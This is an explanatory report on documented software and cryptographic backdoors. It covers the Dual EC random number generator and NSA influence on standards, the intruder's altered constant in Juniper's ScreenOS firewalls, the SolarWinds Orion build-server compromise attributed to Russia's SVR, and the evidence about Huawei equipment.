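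The researchers also found code in BSAFE for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that made both sides of a connection send more random bytes unencrypted. Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, had proposed it in 2008 at the request of the US Department of Defense. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a term that the proposal did not define and that Bernstein and colleagues say is not common among cryptographers. Extended Random would have cut the work of an insider attacking software like the Java version of BSAFE by a factor of about 65,000.

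The code was switched off in the versions that Checkoway and colleagues examined, and they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped it switched on. An earlier survey of internet traffic did find software requesting Extended Random in about one in 77,000 connections.

It is unclear how many servers an insider could have attacked. The Java version of BSAFE labels its connections by default, so the researchers scanned the internet for the label and found it on 386 of 8 million servers. This count covers only one library, in its default configuration, on the usual port for secure web pages. Windows was far more widespread, but Truthout's *Government Standards Agency Strongly Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard* noted that developers had to switch Dual EC on themselves.

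### Did the NSA hold the secret number?

The experiments prove that anyone who held *d* could have broken real connections. Kelsey's account of where the points came from makes the NSA the obvious candidate to have held it. But nobody has published *d*, and the published evidence includes no document in which the NSA says it kept the number.

Johnson's email is the most direct evidence about Q. If he was right, someone once had the number from which *d* follows, and the remaining question is whether they deleted it. An honest designer would have deleted it, but also had an easy way to avoid the question, which the NSA had blocked, according to the same email. The leaked memos add a motive and, in the *Times*'s reading, something close to an admission.

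Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected nobody else to, because it was ugly and slow. He said the agency needed its own parameters in the standard, and others could use whatever they liked. This fits the NSA's reply to the ANSI committee in 2005, but it does not explain why the agency would stop Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or pay RSA to make Dual EC the default for its customers.

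George also doubted that the attack would work in practice, and said nobody had taken up his challenge to generate their own parameters and try it. Checkoway and colleagues had published such an experiment the month before.

The NSA declined to comment on Menn's report. Michael Wertheimer, a former senior NSA official, defended the agency's role in standards in a 2015 article for the American Mathematical Society, which an NSA spokesperson said he had submitted after retiring. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* asks why he could not say whether P and Q contained a backdoor. If the NSA had derived Q from some piece of text, it could clear itself by publishing that text, so its silence counts against it.

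Cryptographers differ in how firmly they conclude that Dual EC was deliberately given a backdoor. Schneier on Security treats an NSA backdoor as known fact. Project Bullrun deliberately leaves open whether anyone created Dual EC with a backdoor, because its aim is to show which attacks are possible. Bernstein and colleagues think the documents and news reports strongly suggest a deliberate campaign. Their view summarizes the evidence best, since the evidence shows much more than a motive and an opportunity but falls short of confirmation.

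### How NIST withdrew the generator

After the first Snowden reports, NIST said in its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* (2013) of 10 September that it would not deliberately weaken a standard, and that the law required it to consult the NSA. In a bulletin the same month, NIST (2013) admitted that the standard had not described where Dual EC's points came from, strongly recommended that people stop using the algorithm, and reopened the text for comment.

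In April 2014, NIST removed the Dual EC generator from its draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It told buyers to ask their suppliers whether products relied on Dual EC, and warned that a product might include Dual EC but use a different generator by default. NIST published the final version without Dual EC in June 2015, nine years after the original standard.

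NIST's outside advisory committee investigated how Dual EC had got into the standard. People involved in the process had known about the security concerns, so the committee's experts blamed several procedural weaknesses. According to NIST, the committee advised that the agency could still ask the NSA for help but must be able to assess and reject its advice. The committee also called for NIST to employ more cryptographers.

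The NSA lost influence abroad too. In *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, Menn (2017) reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel had resisted two other encryption techniques that the agency wanted as international standards. They worried that the NSA was promoting the techniques because it knew how to break them. The agency agreed to drop all but the strongest versions.

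## How did Juniper's firewalls come to be readable by an intruder?

In 2012 an intruder changed one constant in the software of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, which probably let them decrypt customers' traffic. This small change was enough because Juniper had built the random number generator Dual EC into the software four years earlier.

A NetScreen device controls who can reach the computers on a network. It also runs virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt data as it crosses the public internet, for example between two offices. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecom companies and the US Department of Defense.

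Most of what outsiders know about the code comes from *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) and the same team's later version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018). The researchers reconstructed the code from dozens of released versions of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, because they did not have Juniper's source code.

### What Juniper changed in 2008

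Until 2008 ScreenOS used a generator called X9.31, which has no known backdoor. Version 6.2, released that October, added Dual EC, which was supposed to supply starting values to X9.31. X9.31 would then produce the numbers that the device used. Juniper also replaced the Dual EC standard's constant Q with one of its own.

In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that its use of Dual EC was safe because it used its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through X9.31. Using its own Q helps only if nobody kept the matching secret number *d*, and Juniper has never shown how it generated Q. X9.31 should have been enough by itself, because someone who knows *d* needs to see Dual EC's raw output, and X9.31 would have scrambled it.

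But X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. Checkoway and colleagues found five changes in version 6.2 that together made the devices vulnerable to anyone who knew *d*:

| | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC feeding X9.31 | Whoever knows *d* can predict Dual EC |
| New starting values for X9.31 | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | The error below occurs every time |
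| Loop counter | Private to one routine | Shared by two routines | The device skips X9.31 |
| Length of each nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | An eavesdropper sees a complete output |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | One recorded connection is usually enough |

The programming error was in the routine that supplies random numbers:

1. The routine sets a counter to 0.
2. It calls a second routine, which puts 32 bytes of Dual EC output in a storage area, copies them to X9.31 as its starting values, and sets the same counter to 32.
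3. A loop should now overwrite the storage area with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, for as long as the counter is 31 or less.
4. The counter is already at 32, so the loop never starts. The device uses the raw Dual EC output that is still in the storage area.

The error is hard to see because each routine looks reasonable on its own. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug there missed it until Willem Pinckaers, an independent researcher, pointed it out. An accredited laboratory had also certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator, without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

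### From a nonce to the traffic

When two devices set up a VPN connection, each normally sends the other an unencrypted nonce and generates a secret key. On a ScreenOS device, Dual EC generated both, so an eavesdropper who knew *d* could calculate the key from the nonce.

The length of the nonce determined whether the attack was practical. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes of the 32-byte x-coordinate to guess, and 2^96 possibilities are too many to search. A 32-byte nonce contains a full 30-byte output, which leaves only two bytes to guess, plus two bytes of the next output for checking the guess. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes, the length most VPN devices used.

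The attack predicts only later outputs, so breaking a single connection requires a nonce generated before that connection's key. ScreenOS sends its part of the key exchange before its nonce, but version 6.2 prepared nonces in advance and gave them priority over keys. In a simple setup, a newly started device fills its queues with four nonces and then two keys. The first connection takes the first nonce and the first key, which are the first and fifth numbers generated, so an eavesdropper who sees the nonce can calculate the key.

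To test this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose *d* they knew. They made VPN connections in three configurations and decrypted each from its own recorded traffic. Some configurations are safer. One older type of connection also mixes in a password that both sides agreed on beforehand, so the attacker has to guess that too. In an early draft of the paper, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues say they used a password they already knew. Another type encrypts the nonces, which stops the attack.

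### The intruder's two changes

In 2012, the intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another value. The device tests its generator by comparing the generator's output for a known input with a stored answer, so the intruder replaced that answer too. The new Q first appeared in releases from August and September 2012, which Juniper distributed as official software. Juniper was still shipping the intruder's Q in 2013, when it assured customers that it used its own.

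Checkoway and colleagues infer that the intruder knew the *d* for the new Q, though nobody has published that value. It is hard to think of another reason to replace the constant secretly. Testing the output would not have exposed the change, because the numbers look equally random with either Q.

Someone also added a hidden password that gave full control of a device through its remote login. The security company Rapid7 (2015) found that the password looked like one of the many debugging messages in the code and worked with any username. This backdoor was much cruder because a login could leave a record, although a skilled intruder could delete it, and anyone who discovered the password could use it.

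Sources disagree about when the password appeared. Checkoway and colleagues date the first affected release to April 2013, Rapid7 puts the change in late 2013, and Bloomberg says 2014. The 2014 date is hard to reconcile with the other two, but Checkoway and colleagues warn that file dates, release notes and Juniper's website conflict with one another.

### How outsiders worked it out from the patch

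On 17 December 2015 Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall, announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS (Worrall, 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*). He urged customers to install repaired versions immediately but did not explain how the code worked.

Juniper had reissued several old releases with little changed except the removal of the intruder's code, so researchers could find that code by comparing each repaired release with the compromised version. An employee of the security company Fox-IT reported finding the password within six hours.

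The VPN flaw was harder to work out. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post that recorded the researchers' Twitter conversations, describes how they did it. They noticed that one long number had changed, and that the numbers just before it were the constants of a well-known elliptic curve. One early theory, that the intruder had moved the calculations to a weaker curve, did not explain how an eavesdropper could decrypt traffic in real time. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann then found that the software treated the number as an x-coordinate, and that an error message mentioned "EC PRNG", an elliptic-curve random number generator. These clues led the researchers to Dual EC and to Juniper's statement of 2013. The loop error that Pinckaers discovered explained why X9.31 had not blocked the attack.

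Juniper's patch restored the old Q but left Dual EC and the loop error in place, as Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) pointed out. If anyone knew the *d* for Juniper's original Q, the patch gave them back their access. In *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* (January 2016), Worrall said the patched versions were secure, but promised to replace both generators in the first half of the year. He also reported that an investigation with an outside security firm had found no other unauthorised code.

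### How many customers were affected?

According to Juniper's list of compromised versions, the altered Q was in ScreenOS 6.2.0r15 to 6.2.0r18 and 6.3.0r12 to 6.3.0r20, and the hidden password was only in 6.3.0r17 to 6.3.0r20. There is no public count of the devices or customers that ran these versions.

The closest figure to a count of compromised devices comes from Rapid7, whose quick search found about 26,000 NetScreen devices with remote login reachable from the internet. That number includes devices running unaffected versions and excludes compromised devices whose login was closed to outsiders but whose VPN traffic an eavesdropper could still have decrypted.

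The US government's exposure is slightly clearer. A House of Representatives committee wrote to 24 federal agencies and found that 12 were affected. Three of them, including the Treasury, took more than 50 days to finish patching, according to Nextgov's *House panel slams feds for slow patching in Juniper breach* (2016).

Nobody outside the intruder's organisation knows how many customers the intruder spied on. Worrall said in 2015 that Juniper had received no reports of exploitation, and six years later Bloomberg could name no victim other than Juniper. The lack of known victims is weak reassurance, because Juniper said in its security bulletin that there was no way to detect the decryption. The Department of Homeland Security found no attempts to use the flaws against civilian agencies. But Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, replied that attackers who could decrypt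 the data would not have to remove it, according to Nextgov's *Juniper Code Hack Remains a Whodunit* (2016).

### Who asked for Dual EC?

Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer" but would not name the customer, according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from Stephen Lynch's office. Bloomberg identified the customer as the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. They also said Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor and some were worried, but that the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

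This account does not explain why Juniper used its own Q. If the NSA knew the *d* for the standard Q, a different Q would have locked the agency out, unless it had supplied the new Q or obtained the matching *d*. Government certification does not explain the choice either, because certification required the standard points, and Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues note that Juniper never sought it for Dual EC.

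The 2008 changes look suspicious together because each of the first four was necessary for the attack. As far as Checkoway and colleagues can tell, Juniper's own engineers made them. The compiled software cannot show whether the engineers meant to expose the output. Juniper's emails and internal records might, but the company has not released them.

### Who changed Q?

Juniper has blamed a foreign state without naming it. In October 2020 Reuters reported that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was responsible. Reuters cited two people, who would not describe the evidence. Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, quoted the report and complained of "unsubstantiated claims and innuendo".

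The following year, Bloomberg blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. By this account, the hackers stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper noticed the theft but thought they were after trade secrets. The hackers soon returned, got into the server where Juniper prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed Q. Bloomberg says the same group later added the password, but Checkoway and colleagues describe the two changes as apparently unrelated.

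China's foreign ministry objected to what it called arbitrary labelling without conclusive evidence. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* noted in 2021 that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible. Juniper has confirmed the intrusion, and several informed people suspect China was involved, but its role remains unconfirmed.

### What Congress asked

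Hurd's inquiry began in January 2016. He told Reuters that it would also examine whether the NSA was behind the original alteration of ScreenOS (Menn, 2016, *Congress to probe Juniper 'back door'*). The hearing that April produced no public answer.

In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, two other senators and 13 members of the House tried again, asking Juniper why it had used a different Q, who had generated that Q and how (Law Street Media, *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability*). Juniper Networks (2020) replied that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had gained the ability to change the source code, and that the company had reported the attack to the FBI. It said it relied heavily on NIST standards, but did not say who had requested Dual EC or where its Q came from.

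Juniper stated that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analysed ScreenOS, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into Juniper. But after they got in, they apparently modified it to spy on customers.

In early 2021, Wyden and colleagues asked the NSA whether it had requested Dual EC, the non-standard points or Extended Random in Juniper's products. The NSA had told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC, but later said it could not find it.

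### An access route can change hands

Someone who can edit the code of a product that uses Dual EC can choose a new *d*, calculate a matching Q and replace the original Q with it, all without knowing the old *d*. This locks out anyone who knew the old *d* and gives the intruder the access they had. Checkoway and colleagues compare this to swapping the key in an escrow system, where an authority holds a key that can decrypt users' messages. They argue that adding such access to a product that lacked it would generally require far more invasive changes, with a greater risk of discovery.

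The design let anyone who could replace Q read the traffic, regardless of what Juniper intended in 2008. This would be true even if its engineers chose Q at random, kept no *d* and made an honest mistake with the counter. In that case, the intruder turned a dangerous design into a working backdoor rather than taking over an existing one.

The stronger claim, that China took over an American backdoor, needs more evidence. For it to be true, someone in the US government must have known the *d* for Juniper's own Q, which no public evidence shows, and the hackers must have been Chinese. An NSA plot to weaken the original standard, however likely, would not establish either point, because Juniper had replaced the standard's Q.

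## How did SolarWinds updates let Russian intelligence into its customers' networks?

In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and the company unknowingly sent it to thousands of customers in routine updates. The United States and Britain attribute the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The backdoor gave its operators remote control of a computer inside the customer's network, whereas the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls could expose only traffic.

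### What an Orion server could reach

Federal agencies widely used Orion, a program that lets organisations monitor their servers, applications and network devices from one place and manage those devices' settings. To do this, Orion needs accounts on many of the machines. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020), administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges". An intruder who controlled the Orion server could therefore often use accounts that the rest of the network trusted.

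### The first year inside SolarWinds

Nobody has established how the intruders first got into SolarWinds. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the company's investigators narrowed the likely routes to three: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee, for example with a fake email.

The date of entry is also approximate. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) starts the timeline in September 2019, as does *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds later found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, so GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the breach as early as January 2019.

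The intruders spent those months studying the company. They read some employees' email and copied files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products. An Orion release in October 2019 contained changes that appear to have had no purpose except to test whether the intruders could insert code. Nobody noticed the changes, and the intruders prepared the real backdoor over the next four months.

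### Swapping a file during the build

Programmers normally keep source code in a shared repository that records every change, so colleagues can review the changes. A build server then compiles the code, translating it into the program that customers run.

The intruders left the repository alone and tampered with the build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool they used in CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*. It worked like this:

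1. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether the server was compiling Orion.
2. If so, it checked that one particular source file was the version the intruders expected, and went no further if it wasn't.
3. It set the original file aside and put an altered copy, containing the backdoor, in its place.
4. The server compiled the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
5. SUNSPOT put the original file back.

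The main danger for the intruders was a failed build, because SolarWinds' programmers would have looked for the cause. The check in step 2 reduced that risk. The intruders also suppressed any compiler warnings about their code and added a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting a swap. They encrypted its contents with a key that also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike thinks they may have chosen this key on purpose, since a scanner that searched for it would have raised many false alarms.

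SolarWinds then signed the finished program. A digital signature is a number that a company calculates from a file with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file came from that company and that nobody has changed it since. The Orion signature was genuine because SolarWinds had produced the file. But a signature can't show that a program matches the source code that programmers reviewed, and the signed Orion program didn't match it.

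SolarWinds released the compromised updates between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's systems, but customers who had installed an affected version still had the backdoor.

### Two weeks of silence

The backdoor, which researchers call SUNBURST, was in a legitimate Orion component. The security company FireEye was the first to describe it publicly, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). After installation, the backdoor did nothing for a random 12 to 14 days, so a customer who tested the update for a week would have seen nothing wrong.

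SUNBURST then continued only if the server belonged to an organisation's network, and it stopped if it found certain programs that researchers use to analyse malicious software. It could also switch off some security products.

If these checks passed, SUNBURST looked up an internet address that contained the name of the organisation's internal network in coded form, so the intruders could tell whose server it was on. Depending on their reply, it could shut down permanently or connect to a second server, through which they could run programs and copy files on the organisation's server. This traffic imitated the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

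### Picking the victims

The SUNBURST backdoor could not accept commands until the intruders activated it. The security company Netresec used public records of the backdoor's address lookups to work out which networks the intruders had chosen. Its *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* lists 23 internal network names, some belonging to the same organisation, and estimates that about 99.5% of installed backdoors never got past the first stage.

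The intruders had little information for choosing targets, and they apparently made at least one mistake. In May 2020 they activated the backdoor on a network called "WincoreWindows.local". Netresec suspects they mistook it for Microsoft's, but it belonged to a West Virginia company that makes windows and doors. In June they activated the backdoor on a network called "wctc.msft".

The intruders soon relied on other means of access in the networks that interested them. According to FireEye, they preferred to log in with real employees' credentials, from internet addresses in the victim's country, and they removed their backdoors once they had another way in. In some networks they stole the certificate that an organisation uses to confirm its users' identities, which let them issue themselves valid login tokens for email and other online services. CISA saw them target the mailboxes of IT and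 incident-response staff, who would have to remove them.

So deleting SUNBURST did not necessarily get rid of the intruders.

### How 18,000 customers became about 100 victims

The figure of 18,000 that appears in most accounts of the case is a count of downloads.

| Group | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received a compromised update | Up to 18,000 customers | SolarWinds |
| Ran it | No published figure | |
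| Exploited, by the US government's count | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House |
| Exploited through SUNBURST, by the company's count | Fewer than 100 customers | SolarWinds |

The number of customers who ran the compromised version must be lower than 18,000, because some downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not connect to the attackers' servers. SolarWinds has not said how large either group was.

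Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser, gave the government's count of victims at a White House briefing in February 2021 (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). She warned that investigators might find more. Early press reports had put the number of breached organisations above 250, according to SecurityWeek.

The company's estimate is slightly lower than the government's, but the two may not cover the same victims. CISA found that the same intruders had entered some networks without using Orion, for instance by guessing passwords. Those victims count toward the whole campaign but not toward the customers hacked through SUNBURST. SolarWinds also had an interest in a low number, and it extrapolated from a sample of address lookups. But Netresec's independent estimate of 0.5% also supports a low number, since 0.5% of 18,000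 is 90 and fewer than 18,000 backdoors were installed.

These counts do not measure how much the intruders took. Neuberger said they had probably compromised any file or email on an affected network. At the Justice Department alone, they got into employees' email accounts at 27 US Attorneys' offices, according to ChannelE2E.

### Investigators who came close

In late May 2020, months before the public disclosure, Justice Department staff noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion, the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023. The department brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and also consulted Microsoft. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find one. The inquiry wound down that summer, and the department then bought Orion.

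This is probably the first of two customer support cases that SolarWinds later linked to SUNBURST. The company investigated it with the customer and two outside security firms but did not find the cause. It did not find the cause of the second case, in November 2020, either.

Volexity, another security company, was helping an American think tank that the same intruders had broken into repeatedly. In one break-in, the intruders used a stolen secret key to bypass the login codes protecting the think tank's email. When they returned in the summer of 2020, Volexity concluded that they had probably come in through the Orion server, but it could not work out how, so it did not report the break-in to SolarWinds.

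Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products, blocked an attempt to run a hacking tool on one of its own Orion servers that year. It stopped the intrusion but did not discover that the Orion update had made it possible.

Each of these investigators had only one or two incidents to work from, and they were mistakenly looking for an accidental flaw, which would have been in Orion's source code. SUNBURST was never in the source repository, so SolarWinds' engineers could have read every line there without finding it. After June 2020 it was no longer on the build server either.

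### A second phone

FireEye found the backdoor because the intruders made a mistake while using it. FireEye asked employees to confirm their passwords with a code from their phone. In November 2020 its security staff noticed that one employee had two phones registered. They called the employee, who knew nothing about the second phone because an intruder had registered it.

FireEye did not know at first that anyone had tampered with Orion, according to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), a collection of press accounts. On 8 December the company announced that a state had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. Its investigators traced the earliest signs of the break-in to the company's Orion server, took the software apart and found SUNBURST. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its analysis the next day. By then the compromised updates had been circulating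 for almost nine months, and the intruders had entered SolarWinds nearly two years earlier.

Even FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins, missed these intruders in its own network for several months, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told senators. They might be active for three hours one day and then not return for a week, as Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports.

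American intelligence agencies did not raise the alarm. Neuberger explained that they can see almost nothing on private networks, and that the intruders were harder for the government to observe because they had launched their attack from inside the United States.

On the day FireEye published, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion servers. As a safeguard, the intruders had programmed SUNBURST to shut down permanently if its first lookup returned an address in certain ranges, some of which belonged to Microsoft. By 15 December, Microsoft and other companies had taken over the lookup and made it return such an address. This disabled SUNBURST wherever it still depended on that lookup, but it didn't stop the intruders in networks where they had already moved on to other tools.

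### Who was behind it?

In January 2021, CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) called the intruders "likely Russian in origin" and described the operation as intelligence gathering. On 15 April, the United States blamed the SVR, imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. Britain also blamed the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*.

Russia denied involvement from the start. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, told the BBC in May 2021 that he was flattered by the accusation but that it was untrue.

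The compromise is confirmed, since SolarWinds admitted it and the companies involved published detailed analyses. Russia's role is harder to check, because the governments did not release the intelligence behind their attribution. In January 2021 CrowdStrike did not attribute the tools to any known group, and SolarWinds said it had not independently verified who was responsible. But in May 2022 FireEye's former Mandiant division concluded from its own tracking that the intruders were APT29, a group that the American and British governments identify with the SVR. The public has much better evidence about who was responsible here than about who changed the constant in Juniper's firewalls.

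### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, first examined whether some companies had failed to disclose that the hack had affected them. In October 2024 four of them, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, agreed to pay penalties of $990,000 to $4 million each.

The SEC had sued SolarWinds itself a year earlier, along with its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they misled investors about the company's security before the attack and played down the attack afterwards. Its evidence included internal messages that contradicted a statement on the company's website about its security practices.

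In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case, including the claims about what SolarWinds had disclosed after the attack. He also rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls covered cybersecurity, but he allowed the fraud claims about the website statement to continue. In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November, however, the SEC dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

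Even if the SEC had won, the ruling would have been that SolarWinds exaggerated how good its security was. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at the company knew about the backdoor.

### An innocent supplier

The SolarWinds intruders could not control who downloaded an update, so they sent the backdoor to everyone who did and chose their victims afterwards. They also could not influence how SolarWinds handled complaints, and had to hope that its engineers would fail to find the cause. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, chose which customers got machines whose encryption they could break, and had people inside the company who could explain away complaints.

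The intruders needed no accomplices at SolarWinds, so there was no equivalent of Peter Frutiger or Hans Bühler to go to the police or the press. They also did not have to build a company or win customers' trust over decades, because they broke into one existing supplier, whose customers then installed the backdoor themselves.

An innocent supplier has good reason to help once it learns that its product has been compromised. SolarWinds notified its customers, released repaired versions and gave outside researchers the code it believed the intruders had affected, whereas Crypto AG sued its accuser. SolarWinds now compiles its programs in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to break into all three and make the same change in each. This would not protect customers from a dishonest maker, which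 could put a backdoor in the source code and get three matching results.

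## What has been proved about Huawei equipment?

Nobody has publicly shown that Huawei built a backdoor into its network equipment for the Chinese state. British inspectors found serious security flaws in its products, but they blamed bad engineering. Many governments have still restricted or banned the company, largely because of what China could make it do in the future.

Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecom network equipment and operates in more than 170 countries, according to *Huawei*, an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney. Its base stations connect phones to the network, and its routers and switches carry traffic across it. A malicious maker could copy some of that traffic or shut the equipment down. Operators also rely on Huawei for software updates, so an update could add a backdoor years after the purchase.

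### Could China order Huawei to help?

The legal argument against Huawei usually starts with China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, notes that American officials cited this law when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred Huawei from the US telecom supply chain in 2020.

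In 2018, Huawei gave the FCC an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that nothing in Chinese law lets the government make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors, and that Article 8 obliges the intelligence agencies to respect the rights of organisations. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion but said its review was not an opinion on Chinese law. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said he would refuse any request to harm customers.

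Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording of the statute matters much less than whether a company could refuse. Huawei has no independent court in which to challenge the security services or the Communist Party, whereas Apple openly fought the FBI's request to break into an iPhone. Clarke's argument is more convincing than a close reading of Article 7, but it applies more widely than Huawei's critics usually want. The Chinese state could also pressure the Chinese factories and staff of Huawei's European rivals, Nokia and Ericsson, although it has far less hold over their headquarters.

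Huawei's ownership is also disputed. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding reported that a holding company owned Huawei. Ren owned about 1% of the holding company, and a "trade union committee" owned the rest. Employees hold "virtual shares", which Balding and Clarke describe as a contractual right to share in the profits rather than real ownership. They argued that if the committee works like other Chinese trade unions, which answer to the Party, Huawei may in effect belong to the state. Huawei replied that the union holds the shares only because Chinese law limits the number of shareholders such a company can have, and that employees elect the representatives who choose the board.

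The Crypto AG case proves that intelligence services can secretly own a supplier, but nobody has published comparable ownership records for Huawei. Ownership also matters less if Clarke is right that no Chinese company can refuse a state order, because the state could then use Huawei without owning it.

### Four allegations

Evidence about law and ownership can show only that China has an opportunity. Four better-known allegations concern specific equipment or networks.

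In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building. Technicians reportedly noticed in 2017 that the network was busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty, and the organisation then replaced its servers. *Le Monde* relied on unnamed sources. China called the story absurd, and the African Union's leadership denied it.

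Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute later pointed out that Huawei had supplied much of the building's computing and network equipment. Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked anything. Even if the transfers happened, an administrator could have set them up without a backdoor in any product. The case against Huawei is therefore a suspicion based on its role as a supplier.

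The second allegation is better documented. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy, including home internet routers, between 2009 and 2011. Vodafone confirmed that it had found security flaws but rejected the word "backdoor". The main flaw was Telnet, an old service for logging in to a device remotely and typing commands. Vodafone said that engineers commonly use Telnet for diagnosis, that nobody could have reached it from the internet, and that Huawei had simply failed to remove it after development.

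According to Bloomberg's account of Vodafone's internal documents, Huawei said it had removed the Telnet service, but Vodafone's testers found it again. Huawei then said it needed Telnet for manufacturing and offered to switch it off afterwards. The access route existed, and it would meet NIST's loose definition of a backdoor if Huawei had not documented it. Nobody has shown that Huawei left it there to gain access, or that anyone used it.

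The third allegation came from US officials, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2020 that Huawei could secretly use the interception functions in mobile networks. Many countries require operators to be able to tap a suspect's phone for the police, so manufacturers build this function into their equipment. The manufacturer is not supposed to be able to use it without the operator's knowledge. The officials said Huawei had kept such access since at least 2009, and Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said the United States had evidence of this capability. The officials published no technical details. Huawei replied that operators control these functions and that it could not access them without permission.

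A Dutch case makes the claim more plausible. In April 2021 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* described a confidential 2010 report by the consultancy Capgemini for the operator KPN. Capgemini had concluded that Huawei staff could listen to calls on KPN's mobile network and see which numbers the police were tapping. KPN said it had never found that Huawei had taken customer data. Huawei's access came from its work maintaining the network, so it did not require a hidden flaw in the equipment. The report does not show that Huawei had similar access elsewhere.

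The most serious allegation is that Chinese spies used a Huawei update to tap an Australian network. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence had discovered the intrusion in 2012 and told the Americans. The update looked genuine but reprogrammed the equipment to record all communications passing through it and send them to China, according to Inside Towers' *Chinese Allegedly Hacked Australia Using Huawei Equipment in 2012*. The code reportedly deleted itself after a few days. The Australians concluded that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the ranks of the Huawei technicians who maintained the equipment and installed the update, according to Vumetric's *US distrust of Huawei linked in part to malicious software update* (2021).

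Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed the breach to Bloomberg, whose article Data Center Knowledge republished. However, they knew about it from briefings and may all have been repeating the conclusions of one Australian investigation, so they are not independent witnesses.

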